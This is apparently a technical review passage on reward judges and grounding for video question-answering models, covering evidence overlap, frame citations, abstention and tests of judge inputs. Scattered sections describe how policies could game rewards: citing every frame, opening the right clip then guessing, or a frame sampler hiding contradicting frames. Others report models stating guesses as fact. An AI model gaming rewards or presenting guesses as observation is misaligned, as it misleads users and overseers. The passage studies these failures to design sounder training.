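*VideoSEAL* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often correct answers lack support when agents answer questions about long videos by searching for relevant clips over several rounds. An answer counted as temporally ungrounded if none of the spans the agent had accessed overlapped enough with the annotated evidence. Overlap was the shared length divided by the total length the two spans cover, with a threshold of 0.05. A text-only judge also read the record of each search and decided whether it supported the answer.

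On LVBench, between 50% and 89% of the correct answers from six earlier agents were temporally ungrounded. The text-only judge labeled 38% to 71% of their correct answers unsupported. Some of these agents had probably guessed or relied on general knowledge. However, the overlap measure heavily penalizes brief events. A 16-second clip that contains a half-second flash has an overlap of 0.03, so it would count as a miss.

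Qiu and colleagues' own system uses two models. The planner, a language model, searches the video and submits clips to the inspector, a vision-language model that stays fixed during training. The inspector receives only the question and the frames from those clips. It either answers or reports that the evidence is insufficient, in which case the planner keeps searching. This resembles the arrangement with cited frames, except that the inspector answers the question instead of judging an answer.

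They trained the planner with two rewards. The first was 1 for a correct answer. The second multiplied this by a factor that rose with the overlap between the accessed clips and the annotated evidence and reached 1 at an overlap of about 0.05. They also trained a version in which the planner gave the final answer. The table shows the results on LVBench.

| Final answer from | Reward | Accuracy | Correct answers that were temporally ungrounded |
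|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | correctness | 48.2% | 48.3% |
| Planner | correctness × overlap | 50.2% | 43.2% |
| Inspector | correctness | 54.1% | 42.1% |
| Inspector | correctness × overlap | 55.1% | 40.6% |

Letting the inspector make the final decision raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points, while the overlap reward added 1 or 2. LVBench has about 1,500 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, and the smaller gains could be due to chance. Even in the best version, about four in ten correct answers came without enough overlap with the annotated evidence. The overlap reward also measures only where the agent looked, so an agent could earn it by opening the right clip, then ignore the clip and guess.

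The text-only judge marked just 11% of the full system's correct answers as unsupported. Part of that improvement probably comes from the design, because the record the judge reads includes the inspector's answer.

A separate test gave the inspector either a 16-second clip from the annotated evidence or a random clip from elsewhere in the video.

| Inspector | Clip | Declined to answer | Accuracy when it answered |
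|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | wrong | 75.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | right | 21.6% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | wrong | 85.4% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | right | 26.5% | 84.0% |

Both models usually detected when the evidence was missing. But when Qwen2.5-VL answered from the wrong clip, it was right 61% of the time, and a correctness reward would credit all of those answers. Some of the "wrong" clips may have contained useful clues missing from the annotations. If a support check let through 24% of unsupported claims, as this inspector did with wrong clips, the guess in the flash example would be worth about 0.14, less than the 0.2 for "I cannot tell". A support check can therefore be useful without being very accurate.

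### Rewards for citing frames

Developers can also reward the policy for naming the frames behind its answer. In *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a question-answering model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B lists key frames along with its reasoning and answer. If the answer is correct and the format valid, the citations earn

$$\frac{|K| - E}{1 + |K|},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1, where $|K|$ is the number of valid frame numbers and $E$ the number of invalid ones. "Valid" means only that the frame exists and that the list doesn't repeat it.

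One valid citation scores 0.5, three score 0.75, and citing all 16 training frames scores 0.94. The policy can therefore score well by citing every frame, and the reward doesn't depend on whether a cited frame supports the claim. If the policy correctly guessed that the light never flashed, it would get the same credit for citing 16 dark frames as for citing 16 frames of the wall.

Removing this reward lowered accuracy from 43.3% to 41.0% on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, and from 54.2% to 52.1% on Video-MMMU, which uses educational videos. It also lowered an "evidence grounding score" from 0.72 to 0.58. But half of that score measures whether the cited frame numbers are valid, and the other half how far they agree with frames cited in other responses to the same question. A model that always cited every frame would score a perfect 1. These results suggest that asking for citations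 may help the model answer, but they don't show that the citations support the answers.

When it answers a question after training, the method generates several candidate answers, picks one, and has the model check whether the cited frames support it. Skipping this check lowered the score by 1.1 points on MVBench, a general video benchmark, and by 1.6 on LVBench. The same model writes and checks the answer, so it may repeat its own misreadings.

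*ReWatch-R1* (2025) instead bases part of its reward on whether a language model can reach the correct answer from the observations that the policy wrote down. This catches answers that don't follow from those observations. However, a policy that reported a flash it hadn't seen would pass this check whenever a flash had really occurred. A judge would need to look at the policy's frames to catch the invention.

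### Answering from thin evidence

Training can also teach a policy to respond differently when its frames contain little evidence. In *EVAThink*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to decide when to write out its reasoning before answering. For each question, they made two versions of the video by cropping it around the evidence or joining an unrelated video to it. They then took 32 evenly spaced frames from each version. The relevant part filled more of the "dense" version, so more of the frames came from that part.

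Wu and colleagues kept a pair only if it passed two tests, each based on eight attempts per setting. The model had to give at least two more correct direct answers on the dense version than on the sparse one, and reasoning had to add at least two correct answers on the sparse version. They call such gaps "recoverable", but reasoning recovers only accuracy, not a moment that the frames missed. The filter probably removed many of the cases in which "I cannot tell" would have been the best response.

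In the first stage of training, a correct answer earned 2 points if the model used the preferred mode, which was a direct answer for dense versions and reasoning for sparse ones, and 1 point otherwise. Wrong answers earned 0 or −1, depending on the mode, and "I cannot tell" would have counted as wrong. With four options, a policy that reasoned about a sparse version and then picked at random would earn 0.5 points on average, so guessing always had a higher expected reward than abstaining.

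With 64 frames, average accuracy across six benchmarks rose from 64.2% to 65.6%. On 200 pairs that Wu and colleagues held out from training, the model reasoned on 83% of the sparse versions but 22% of the dense ones. This suggests that a policy can learn to detect when it has too little evidence, and a different reward might also teach it to report this. But all 200 pairs came from cropping, so the dense version was always the shorter video with more closely spaced frames. The model may have responded to the spacing rather than the evidence.

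A policy can make a flat claim, offer a hedged guess, or refuse to answer. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* tests for all three with ClueProbe, a benchmark of 1,721 questions about clips of 3 to 60 seconds. Of the questions, 661 are answerable, 429 are "guessable" because a visible clue narrows down the answer, and 631 are unanswerable. In one guessable example, a worker is scraping a patch of floor next to a finished section, which hints at what the worker will do next.

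With an ordinary prompt, ten question-answering models gave the answer the clue supported on an average of 77% of guessable questions. They presented it as a guess on only 1.1% and stated it as fact on the rest. A user couldn't have told these inferences apart from things the models had seen.

The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on 546 example responses. For the 147 examples with guessable questions, one version learned to refuse and the other learned to write "Probably X, because C", where C was the clue. The table shows the results with a prompt that allowed an answer, a guess or a refusal.

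| Qwen3-VL-8B | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Guessable: correct hedged guess | Guessable: refused | Unanswerable: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 89.3% | 2.7% | 1.6% | 51.3% | 86.8% |
| Trained to refuse | 79.9% | 15.7% | 0.0% | 91.6% | 99.2% |
| Trained to guess | 84.4% | 2.1% | 40.4% | 30.8% | 87.3% |

Training the model to refuse whenever the evidence was incomplete also made it refuse more answerable questions. Training it to hedge avoided this, but it then hedged some answers it should have stated plainly. The training used example responses instead of rewards, but the result suggests that a reward should have a middle level for a hedged guess that cites a visible clue. In the workshop, "the saw was probably running, because sawdust is flying" would qualify. For the light, the policy could accurately report that the light was dark in every frame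 and add that the frames are 3.3 seconds apart.

Seven of the eight open models refused less often when the missing evidence lay before or after the clip than they did for other kinds of gap. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 56.0% of unanswerable questions about details that were too small or blurred, but only 13.6% of those about events outside the clip. The warning light may pose a similar problem, because a flash between two frames is also missing in time and leaves no blur or obstruction for the policy to detect.

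A support check needs labels that depend on the frames. *VirtueBench* has 1,328 items with such labels, along with timestamps for the supporting evidence. Developers could use labels like these to reward "I cannot tell" at one frame budget and a definite answer at a larger one. Varying the budget during training should also discourage the policy from learning to refuse every question about warning lights.

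### Training with two views of the same video

We found no experiment that trains the same policy twice, once with a judge that sees the policy's frames and once with a judge that sees different frames. The closest studies have no judge and use a second view of the video to guide a question-answering model.

In *Frame Differential On-Policy Self-Distillation for Video Reasoning* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote eight responses to each question from 8 frames. It then calculated how likely it would have been to write each token if it had seen 32 frames, including the original 8. Training moved the 8-frame probabilities towards the 32-frame ones, mainly for tokens whose probability rose more than the average for that response. Scoring a finished response takes much less computation than writing one, so it was practical to use more frames for scoring. This is also a reason to give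 extra frames to a judge instead of the policy.

The method raised the average accuracy of two models, each tested with 16, 32 and 64 frames, by 0.8 to 1.3 points over the best of three other reinforcement-learning methods. The gains are small but consistent, and suggest that extra frames can provide a useful training signal. But the benchmarks measured accuracy, not whether the model became more likely to state things its frames didn't support.

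The method could well encourage this. If the policy guesses that the light flashed, and the flash appears only in the 32-frame view, training makes the policy more likely to repeat that guess from 8 frames that don't show the flash. The method ignores responses with a total reward of zero or less, but a wrong answer with reasoning of moderate length earns 0.3 for length, so the method still trains on some wrong answers.

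Venkatraman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Self-Distillation*, used 12 frames for the view that the model learned from and 24 for the view that guided it. The two sets shared only the first and last frames. The training videos were 20-second animations in which objects appeared, disappeared, moved or changed colour. Successive changes were at least 1.1 seconds apart. The 24 frames were 0.87 seconds apart, so at least one always fell between any two changes. The 12 frames were 1.8 seconds apart and could miss the state between two changes.

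The strongest version raised accuracy on VSTAT, a benchmark for tracking counts and changing states, from 34.7% to 37.4%. The researchers also report a 4.5-point gain in counting actions in real videos. The training questions were about what was currently visible, and most changes in the animations lasted, so the smaller set of frames often contained the answer too. In such cases, the larger set helps the model learn to read its own frames better, but it can't do this for a flash that appears only in the larger set.

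*Video-OPSD* (2026) gives the guiding model only frames from the annotated evidence, and gives the student those frames plus others from the rest of the video. The guiding model therefore has no frames that the student lacks, and its visual advantage comes from having fewer frames to search through. But it also receives the correct answer, so it can still push the student towards a conclusion that the frames don't support.

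### When the policy chooses its own frames

Showing the policy and the judge the same frames becomes riskier when the policy selects them. *MSJoE* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a question-answering model together with its frame sampler. The model takes a low-resolution preview of the video and writes up to four search queries. CLIP compares the queries with frames sampled at one per second, and a small network turns the similarity scores into the probability of choosing each frame. Both the model and the sampler receive a reward when the answer is correct.

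The table shows accuracy with 32 frames. In the middle row, an untrained model answered from the frames that the trained system had chosen.

| Frames and model | MLVU | LongVideoBench | Video-MME, long videos | LVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform frames, untrained model | 61.5% | 55.0% | 49.9% | 36.5% |
| Chosen frames, untrained model | 68.7% | 58.2% | 52.1% | 44.8% |
| Chosen frames, trained model | 69.3% | 60.1% | 54.1% | 46.4% |

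The full system gained an average of 6.8 points across the four benchmarks. The untrained model gained 5.2 points when given the chosen frames, so most of the benefit came from better frames. A smaller part came from training the model to write queries and use the results.

The rewards don't depend on whether the chosen frames show the answer. Before joint training, the sampler was trained on questions of known difficulty. If the original model had never answered a question correctly from uniformly sampled frames, a correct answer earned the sampler 10 points and a wrong one carried no penalty. Tan and colleagues treat such a success as a strong sign that the sampler found the key frames, but a lucky guess would earn the same 10 points.

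An answer key doesn't depend on which frames the sampler picks. If a judge saw only those frames, the sampler could learn to leave out the ones that contradict the policy's response, such as a frame showing the guard up while the blade is turning. The eight responses in a training group can also come from eight different sets of frames, which would make their scores hard to compare.

To prevent this, the judge needs some frames that the policy can't influence. For the workshop video, it could receive 64 evenly spaced frames along with the frames that each policy response used. If the guard stayed up for more than 9.4 seconds while the saw was running, at least one of the evenly spaced frames would show it, whichever frames the policy selected.

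## Testing the judge's input and letting it abstain

When a judge gets a claim wrong, the deciding frame may have been missing, or the judge may have misread it. Four changes to the input help to distinguish these causes. The tests need a set of labelled claims about order, counts and rare events, half of them true and half false, with the times of the events that decide them. The prompt, responses and image resolution should stay fixed throughout. Running the judge twice on identical input at the start gives a noise floor for the later comparisons, because some verdicts change even when the input doesn't.

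### Score the judge without frames

In the first test, the judge gets the question and the responses but no frames. If it scores 65% without frames and 70% with them, the frames add only five points, and the rest of its accuracy above chance comes from the wording or from general knowledge.

Models often answer questions about a video they haven't been given. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra refused 47.9% of unanswerable questions with the video and 5.2% without it. Qwen3-VL-8B refused about 10% either way. These are question-answering models, but a judge may give a verdict without a video just as readily.

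Blank frames and frames from an unrelated video are useful test variants, but passing these tests is only weak evidence that a judge can tell when ordinary footage lacks the answer. Some models in the same study detected many blank or mismatched clips but missed most of the cases where ordinary footage showed the scene without the needed evidence. A judge that flags a black screen may still conclude that the warning light never flashed because it was dark in 180 frames, even though it could have flashed between them.

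### Supply the deciding frames

The second test gives the judge oracle evidence. A person should check that these frames show the deciding moment, because a frame with the right timestamp can still miss it. *FORTE* (2026), which introduces a keyframe selector, describes a question about an object that appears at 16:46 in a 42-minute video. Two other selectors kept a nearby frame that showed only the edge of the object. In another example, a frame fell inside the annotated interval but didn't show the required detail.

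Evaluators also have to choose the frames before seeing the verdicts. *TempCore* (2025) tried every window of neighbouring frames and kept the one that worked best for each question. These windows beat uniform sampling by an average of 25.2 points on long-video benchmarks and 9.9 on short ones, but *TempCore* warns that selecting them this way may inflate the gap. A model that guessed a yes-or-no answer independently for each of five windows would get at least one right 97% of the time.

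Oracle frames can also reveal a count, as may have happened when Baskar and colleagues supplied frames around every bounce of a ball. Almost none of Gemini 3.6 Flash's correct counts came with a list of times that matched the bounces, though the model may have misjudged the times because it received separate frames instead of a video. For the knocks, it is safer to supply the whole burst at 8 frames per second, along with similar stretches in which the worker doesn't knock.

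### Shift the sampling times

The third test keeps the number of frames fixed and shifts all the sampling times by a fraction of the interval between frames. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* with four open question-answering models and eight frames per video. To reduce the effect of option order, they took each model's most common answer over ten orderings of the options. Shifting the sampling times changed 15% to 20% of the answers, but accuracy changed by less than two points. Rerunning two of the models on the same frames changed only 2.3% and 3.7% of their answers.

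Many of these answers were unstable even with the same frames. Two sets of five orderings disagreed on about 19% of questions, and changing the sampling times added 6 to 9 points. More frames made the answers more stable, but with 32 frames, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still changed 12.4% of its answers on one benchmark and 22.1% on another.

Comparing a judge's verdict with what a person can see in each set of frames helps identify the source of its errors. If the judge rejects "the light never flashed" only at sampling offsets where a frame shows the flash, its errors come from gaps between frames. If its verdict changes even though both sets show the same evidence, the judge is unstable.

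Zhu and colleagues reduce instability by averaging the model's answer probabilities over three sets of eight frames, each sampled at a different offset. When they shifted all the sampling times by half a step, 10.1% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers changed, compared with 18.2% when the model read a single set of eight frames and 13.3% when it read all 24 frames at once. The three passes took about three times as long as one.

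Averaging suits claims about lasting scenes but works badly for rare events. Suppose a developer splits 180 frames of the workshop video into three interleaved sets of 60. A one-second flash can appear in only one set, so the two sets without it would outweigh the one that shows it. One clear detection should be enough to refute the claim that the light never flashed.

### Remove the deciding frames

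The fourth test replaces the deciding frames with nearby frames that don't show the event, keeping the number of frames and their timestamps the same. As a control, it replaces the same number of other frames. A judge that relies on the deciding frames should change its verdict much more often when those frames are replaced than in the control. Cao and colleagues found this pattern for models that could identify the order of events. Several random choices of control frames are better than one, since a single choice may happen to include something useful.

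A true claim that the light never flashed has no deciding frame to remove. A tester can instead edit one frame so that the light is on and check whether the judge now rejects the claim.

### Telling a missing frame from a misread one

Each claim type needs separate acceptance rates for true and false claims. With 100 true and 100 false claims of a type, each rate has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so the test can detect a large failure but not rank similar judges.

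| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The score without frames is close to the normal score | Clues in the wording | Better test claims |
| The score is low with the usual frames but high with the deciding ones | Missing frames, or deciding frames lost among many others | Denser sampling or retrieval |
| The score stays low with the deciding frames | Misreading or faulty reasoning | Higher resolution or a different judge |
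| Verdicts follow whether the event is visible at each offset | Gaps between frames | Closer spacing |
| Verdicts change although the visible evidence doesn't | Instability | Averaging over offsets |
| Removing the deciding frames matters no more than the control | The judge doesn't use them | A different judge, even if its score is high |

To diagnose a single error, a careful person can look at exactly the frames the judge received. If they can't decide the claim from those frames, the evidence was missing. If they can, the next step is to give the judge only the deciding frames. A correct verdict then suggests that the judge had overlooked them among the other frames.

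If the judge is still wrong, enlarging the relevant part of the frame tests whether the detail was too small. Replacing the frame with an accurate written description tests whether the judge misread the picture or reasoned badly about it. If the judge is right with the description but wrong with the picture, it misread the picture. *VideoJudge* (2025) used a similar substitution on a larger scale, comparing video judges with text-only judges that received detailed descriptions from Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Those descriptions could omit or invent details, so a person should write or check any used for diagnosis.

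The share of errors that involve missing frames can differ a lot between settings. *PlaylistEval* found that the deciding frame was absent in about three-quarters of the errors it audited. In Moment-Video at 8 frames per second, most errors occurred on questions with sufficient frames.

### The reversal test

Cao and colleagues propose a test for claims about the order of events that can run on every video without labels. The test plays the frames backwards, which reverses the order of two events but doesn't change the model's prior about which comes first.

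The software samples the video at several offsets. For each offset $j$, it asks which event came first, without telling the model what anyone has claimed. Let $u_j$ be the probability that the model gives to "A came first" when the frames are in order, and $\bar{u}_j$ the probability when they are reversed. The test averages the differences over $n$ offsets:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(u_j - \bar{u}_j).$$

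If $R$ is at least 0.3, the test outputs that A came first. If $R$ is −0.3 or below, it outputs that B came first. Otherwise, the test runs again with more frames, and it abstains if $R$ is still between these thresholds at the largest budget.

Suppose a response about the workshop claims that the worker measured a board before sweeping the floor. The worker swept first, but the model's prior is that people measure first and clean up later. The table shows invented probabilities for "measured first".

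| Offset | Frames in order | Frames reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.34 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.96 | −0.41 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.95 | −0.30 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.95 | −0.35 |

With the frames in order, the model would wrongly accept the claim. But it gives "measured first" a much higher probability when the frames are reversed, so $R$ is −0.35 and the test correctly rejects the claim. If the frames had missed both events, the two probabilities would have been about equal and the test would have returned a request for more frames.

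The next table gives results for the five models that could read order and for Qwen3-VL-8B, which could not. The last column counts every abstention as a coin toss, which gives a rough comparison between the test and a model that always answers.

| Model | Accuracy when always answering, 32 frames | Videos the test answered | Accuracy on those videos | Accuracy with coin tosses for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
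| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.51 | 47% | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 0.75 | 74% | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.71 | 70% | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.65 | 63% | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.78 | 85% | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.50 | 9% | 0.43 | 0.49 |

The accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 therefore applies only to the videos for which the test gave an answer, but the improvement remains after allowing for abstentions. The average budget was 15 to 21 frames for the five models. This understates the computation required, since each offset needs two passes and a video may need several rounds. Lowering the threshold produces answers for more videos but reduces accuracy. At 0.1, the five models together answered 90% of videos with an accuracy of 0.88, while at 0.5 they answered 44% with an accuracy of 0.99.

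An abstention doesn't show whether the frames missed the events or the model couldn't interpret the frames. Qwen3-VL-8B abstained on 91% of videos, so a judge built on it might abstain on nearly every video unless its training had improved its ability to tell the order of events.

The test also can't detect a model that identifies the order correctly when asked neutrally but agrees with a confident false claim about it. The verdict should therefore come from the sign of $R$, and the judge shouldn't be able to overrule it after reading the response. If the model confuses the two actions, $R$ can be large with the wrong sign. If the judge normally receives timestamps, the software must keep them in ascending order when it reverses the frames, or they could reveal the original order.

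The original workshop claim, that the guard was closed before the saw started, doesn't suit this test. Measuring and sweeping look much the same backwards, but a closing guard looks like an opening one and a starting saw looks like a stopping one, so the reversed frames show neither event in the claim. Cao and colleagues tested clips of distinct, unrelated actions, so the test's accuracy on real procedures is unknown.

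### Counts and rare events

Reversing the frames can't test claims about counts or rare events, because it doesn't change how many times the worker knocked or whether the light flashed. No equally well-tested alternative seems to exist for these claims. Cao and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to other claims if some edit reverses the correct answer without affecting the model's prior.

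For the warning light, that edit could be switching the light on in one frame of a copy. If the judge can detect the light, its confidence that the light flashed should rise sharply. If its confidence stays low, it can't detect a flash at this size and resolution, and its verdict on "never flashed" is worthless. Even if the judge passes this test, the original frames may have missed a flash, so the software should also check that the frame spacing is shorter than the shortest flash that matters.

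The software could remove the frames of one knock and check whether the judge's count falls from five to four. Adding knocks would be a worse test, because Gemini 3.6 Flash's counts generally became less accurate as the number of events rose. But the count can fall by one and still be wrong. If two knocks were missing from the original frames, the judge might count three and then two.

Another option is to ask the judge for the time of each event along with the count. When Baskar and colleagues did this for videos with one to three events at 2.5 or more per second, Gemini counted correctly 17.2% of the time, and most of those correct counts came with times that didn't match. But the tolerance for a match was 0.2 seconds or less, and the model received one frame per second, which is too sparse to time events that precisely. The check makes more sense when frames are sampled more densely.

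### Why stable accuracy can hide unstable rewards

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent completed a task on a computer. By default, each judge received the last five screenshots and a written log of the agent's thoughts and actions. Showing the last three screenshots instead, or the first screenshot and the last two, changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but each change reversed 5% to 7% of individual verdicts.

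Both results are possible because the reversals cancel. If 60 of 1,000 verdicts change, 30 from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. But training uses each verdict separately, so 60 rewards still change. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest training run needs 51,200 verdicts. At the same rate, roughly 2,600 to 3,600 of them would depend on which screenshots the judge received.

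If each verdict has an independent 6% chance of being reversed, at least one verdict changes in 39% of groups of eight responses. When all eight responses are correct and judged correctly, their GRPO advantages are zero. If the judge wrongly rejects one, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets 0.38, which pushes the policy strongly away from a correct response.

Sun and colleagues also measured a noise floor by running the same judge again on the same input, which reversed 6% to 9% of verdicts. They conclude that changing the screenshots had no more effect than the model's own randomness. But the noise test used a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model choose its words partly at random, while the screenshot tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word. Repeating the greedy runs would give a comparable noise floor, which could be much lower,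 as it was in Zhu and colleagues' repeated runs. Some of the 5% to 7% may therefore be a real effect of the screenshots.

Removing the written log mattered more, lowering accuracy by 7.2 points and reversing 22.7% of verdicts. A judge of responses about a video usually has no such log, so changing its frames could have a larger effect than in these tests.

Average accuracy can also hide a judge that is useless for one type of claim. If the light flashes in 5% of videos and the judge always accepts "it never flashed", its accuracy is 95% but its informedness is zero. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of reinforcement learning with this kind of unreliable reward. In the model, correct responses become more common if informedness is above zero, training has no consistent direction at zero, and errors take over if it is negative. A policy trained with this judge would therefore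 learn nothing from its verdicts on flashes.

### Supported, refuted or insufficient

A judge can avoid guessing if it can return "insufficient" as well as "supported" or "refuted". For the claim that the light never flashed, one lit frame means "refuted". With 180 dark frames, the right verdict is "insufficient", because "supported" requires frames close enough together to catch any flash that matters.

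Abstaining is different from declaring a tie. The judge prompt in *Omni-Reward* (2025) has one option for both "equally good" and "cannot decide", and instructs the judge to avoid it. A judge following these instructions has to guess when its ten frames miss the deciding moment. If it chooses that option anyway, nobody can tell which meaning applies.

A judge may abstain much more often when the prompt explicitly offers that option. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 10.6% of unanswerable questions with an ordinary prompt and 86.8% when the prompt allowed a direct answer, a guess or a refusal. *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?* (2025) reports that training on unanswerable questions also made video models better at rejecting questions that can't be answered from the video.

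*MiniVer-V* (Chen, Kong and Cai, 2026) combines the three verdicts with a search for the smallest sufficient set of evidence. Its benchmark has 195 short videos, each with a factual claim. The evidence is written descriptions of frames, passages of speech and web search results. A language model ranks these items by relevance, and the software adds them one at a time from a pool of at most ten. After each addition, the model classifies the evidence as sufficient or not. If it outputs "sufficient" with a confidence of at least 0.8, the software stops adding items, removes any that are unnecessary and returns a verdict. If the pool runs out first, the verdict is "insufficient".

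The table gives results with Claude Sonnet 4. Macro-F1 averages a combined measure of precision and recall over the three verdicts.

| Method | Items of evidence | Macro-F1 | Insufficient cases found | "Insufficient" verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence | 27.7 | 0.518 | 25.4% | 50.0% |
| All evidence, abstaining below 0.8 confidence | 27.7 | 0.525 | 27.1% | 51.6% |
| Search, with a verdict even if the pool runs out | 4.1 | 0.469 | 20.3% | 33.3% |
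| Search with abstention | 4.5 | 0.510 | 39.0% | 37.7% |

The search with abstention did about as well overall as using all the evidence, and its final set had a sixth as many items. Finding that set takes many calls to the model, so the search doesn't necessarily save computation. It also found nearly twice as many insufficient cases as the search without abstention. Its absolute results are still poor, since it missed 61% of the insufficient cases and its accuracy of 54.4% is only 4.7 points higher than the accuracy of calling every claim "supported".

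Most of the useful evidence came from the web. In the version without abstention, removing the search results lowered Macro-F1 from 0.469 to 0.273, while removing everything from the video made no significant difference. *MiniVer-V* is therefore better evidence about fact-checking than about reading frames, and Chen and colleagues note that it doesn't model motion. The same search could stop too early on the warning light, because a model might reach 80% confidence after a few dark frames. For claims that something never happened, a fixed rule about frame spacing is safer than relying on the model's confidence.

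### What training can do with an abstention

| Option | Bias it can introduce |
|---|---|
| Drop the sample | Leaves mostly easy claims, and may keep evidence for only one side |
| Fetch more frames | Gives some claims more chances of a false detection |
| Send it to a person | Applies a different standard to the hardest claims |
| Give a neutral reward | Makes claims that nobody can check a safe choice |

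Sun and colleagues used a form of the first option to build training data for their own judge. They kept a recording only when several strong judges nearly all agreed, which left about 85% of them. Judges trained on these data improved substantially, so the filter can be worthwhile, but it removes ambiguous cases and keeps mistakes that the judges share. Judges in their benchmark wrongly accepted failures about three times as often as they wrongly rejected successes.

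Dropping abstentions is especially risky for rare events, because a frame can prove that the light flashed but can rarely prove that it didn't. Suppose the light flashes for one second in half of all videos. The policy has 180 frames, and the judge has those plus another 180 halfway between them. In 18% of the videos where the policy sees no flash, the judge's extra frames show one, so the judge supports "it flashed" and refutes "it never flashed". In the other 82%, it abstains on both claims. If training drops those abstentions, every remaining reward favours "it flashed", even though that claim is false in 59% of all videos where the policy sees no flash.

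A neutral reward of 0.5 doesn't fix this. The expected reward would be 0.59 for "it flashed" and 0.41 for "it never flashed", almost exactly the reverse of how often the two claims are true. Checking both claims against the policy's own frames would avoid the problem, because those frames support neither. A neutral reward also rewards a weak policy for being vague. If only 40% of the policy's checkable claims are true, its average reward is higher for claims that nobody can check.

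Fetching more frames can settle whether there was a flash if the new frames are close enough together to support "never flashed" as well as "flashed". For a one-second flash in the workshop video, that takes 600 frames. The judge should use the same new frames for every response in the group. Each extra round gives the judge another chance to mistake a reflection for a flash, as judging separate windows of a video does, so the number of rounds needs a fixed limit.

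People can review only a small share of abstentions. Labelling and checking the 1,019 recordings in *OSReward* took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes each. If a judge abstained on 5% of the 51,200 verdicts in a training run, reviewing them at that rate would take about 2,000 hours. A single claim about a short video should be quicker to review, but developers would probably still have to limit review to a random sample. Reviewers also need to know whether to check the claim against the full video or the policy's frames, since only checking against the policy's frames catches lucky guesses.
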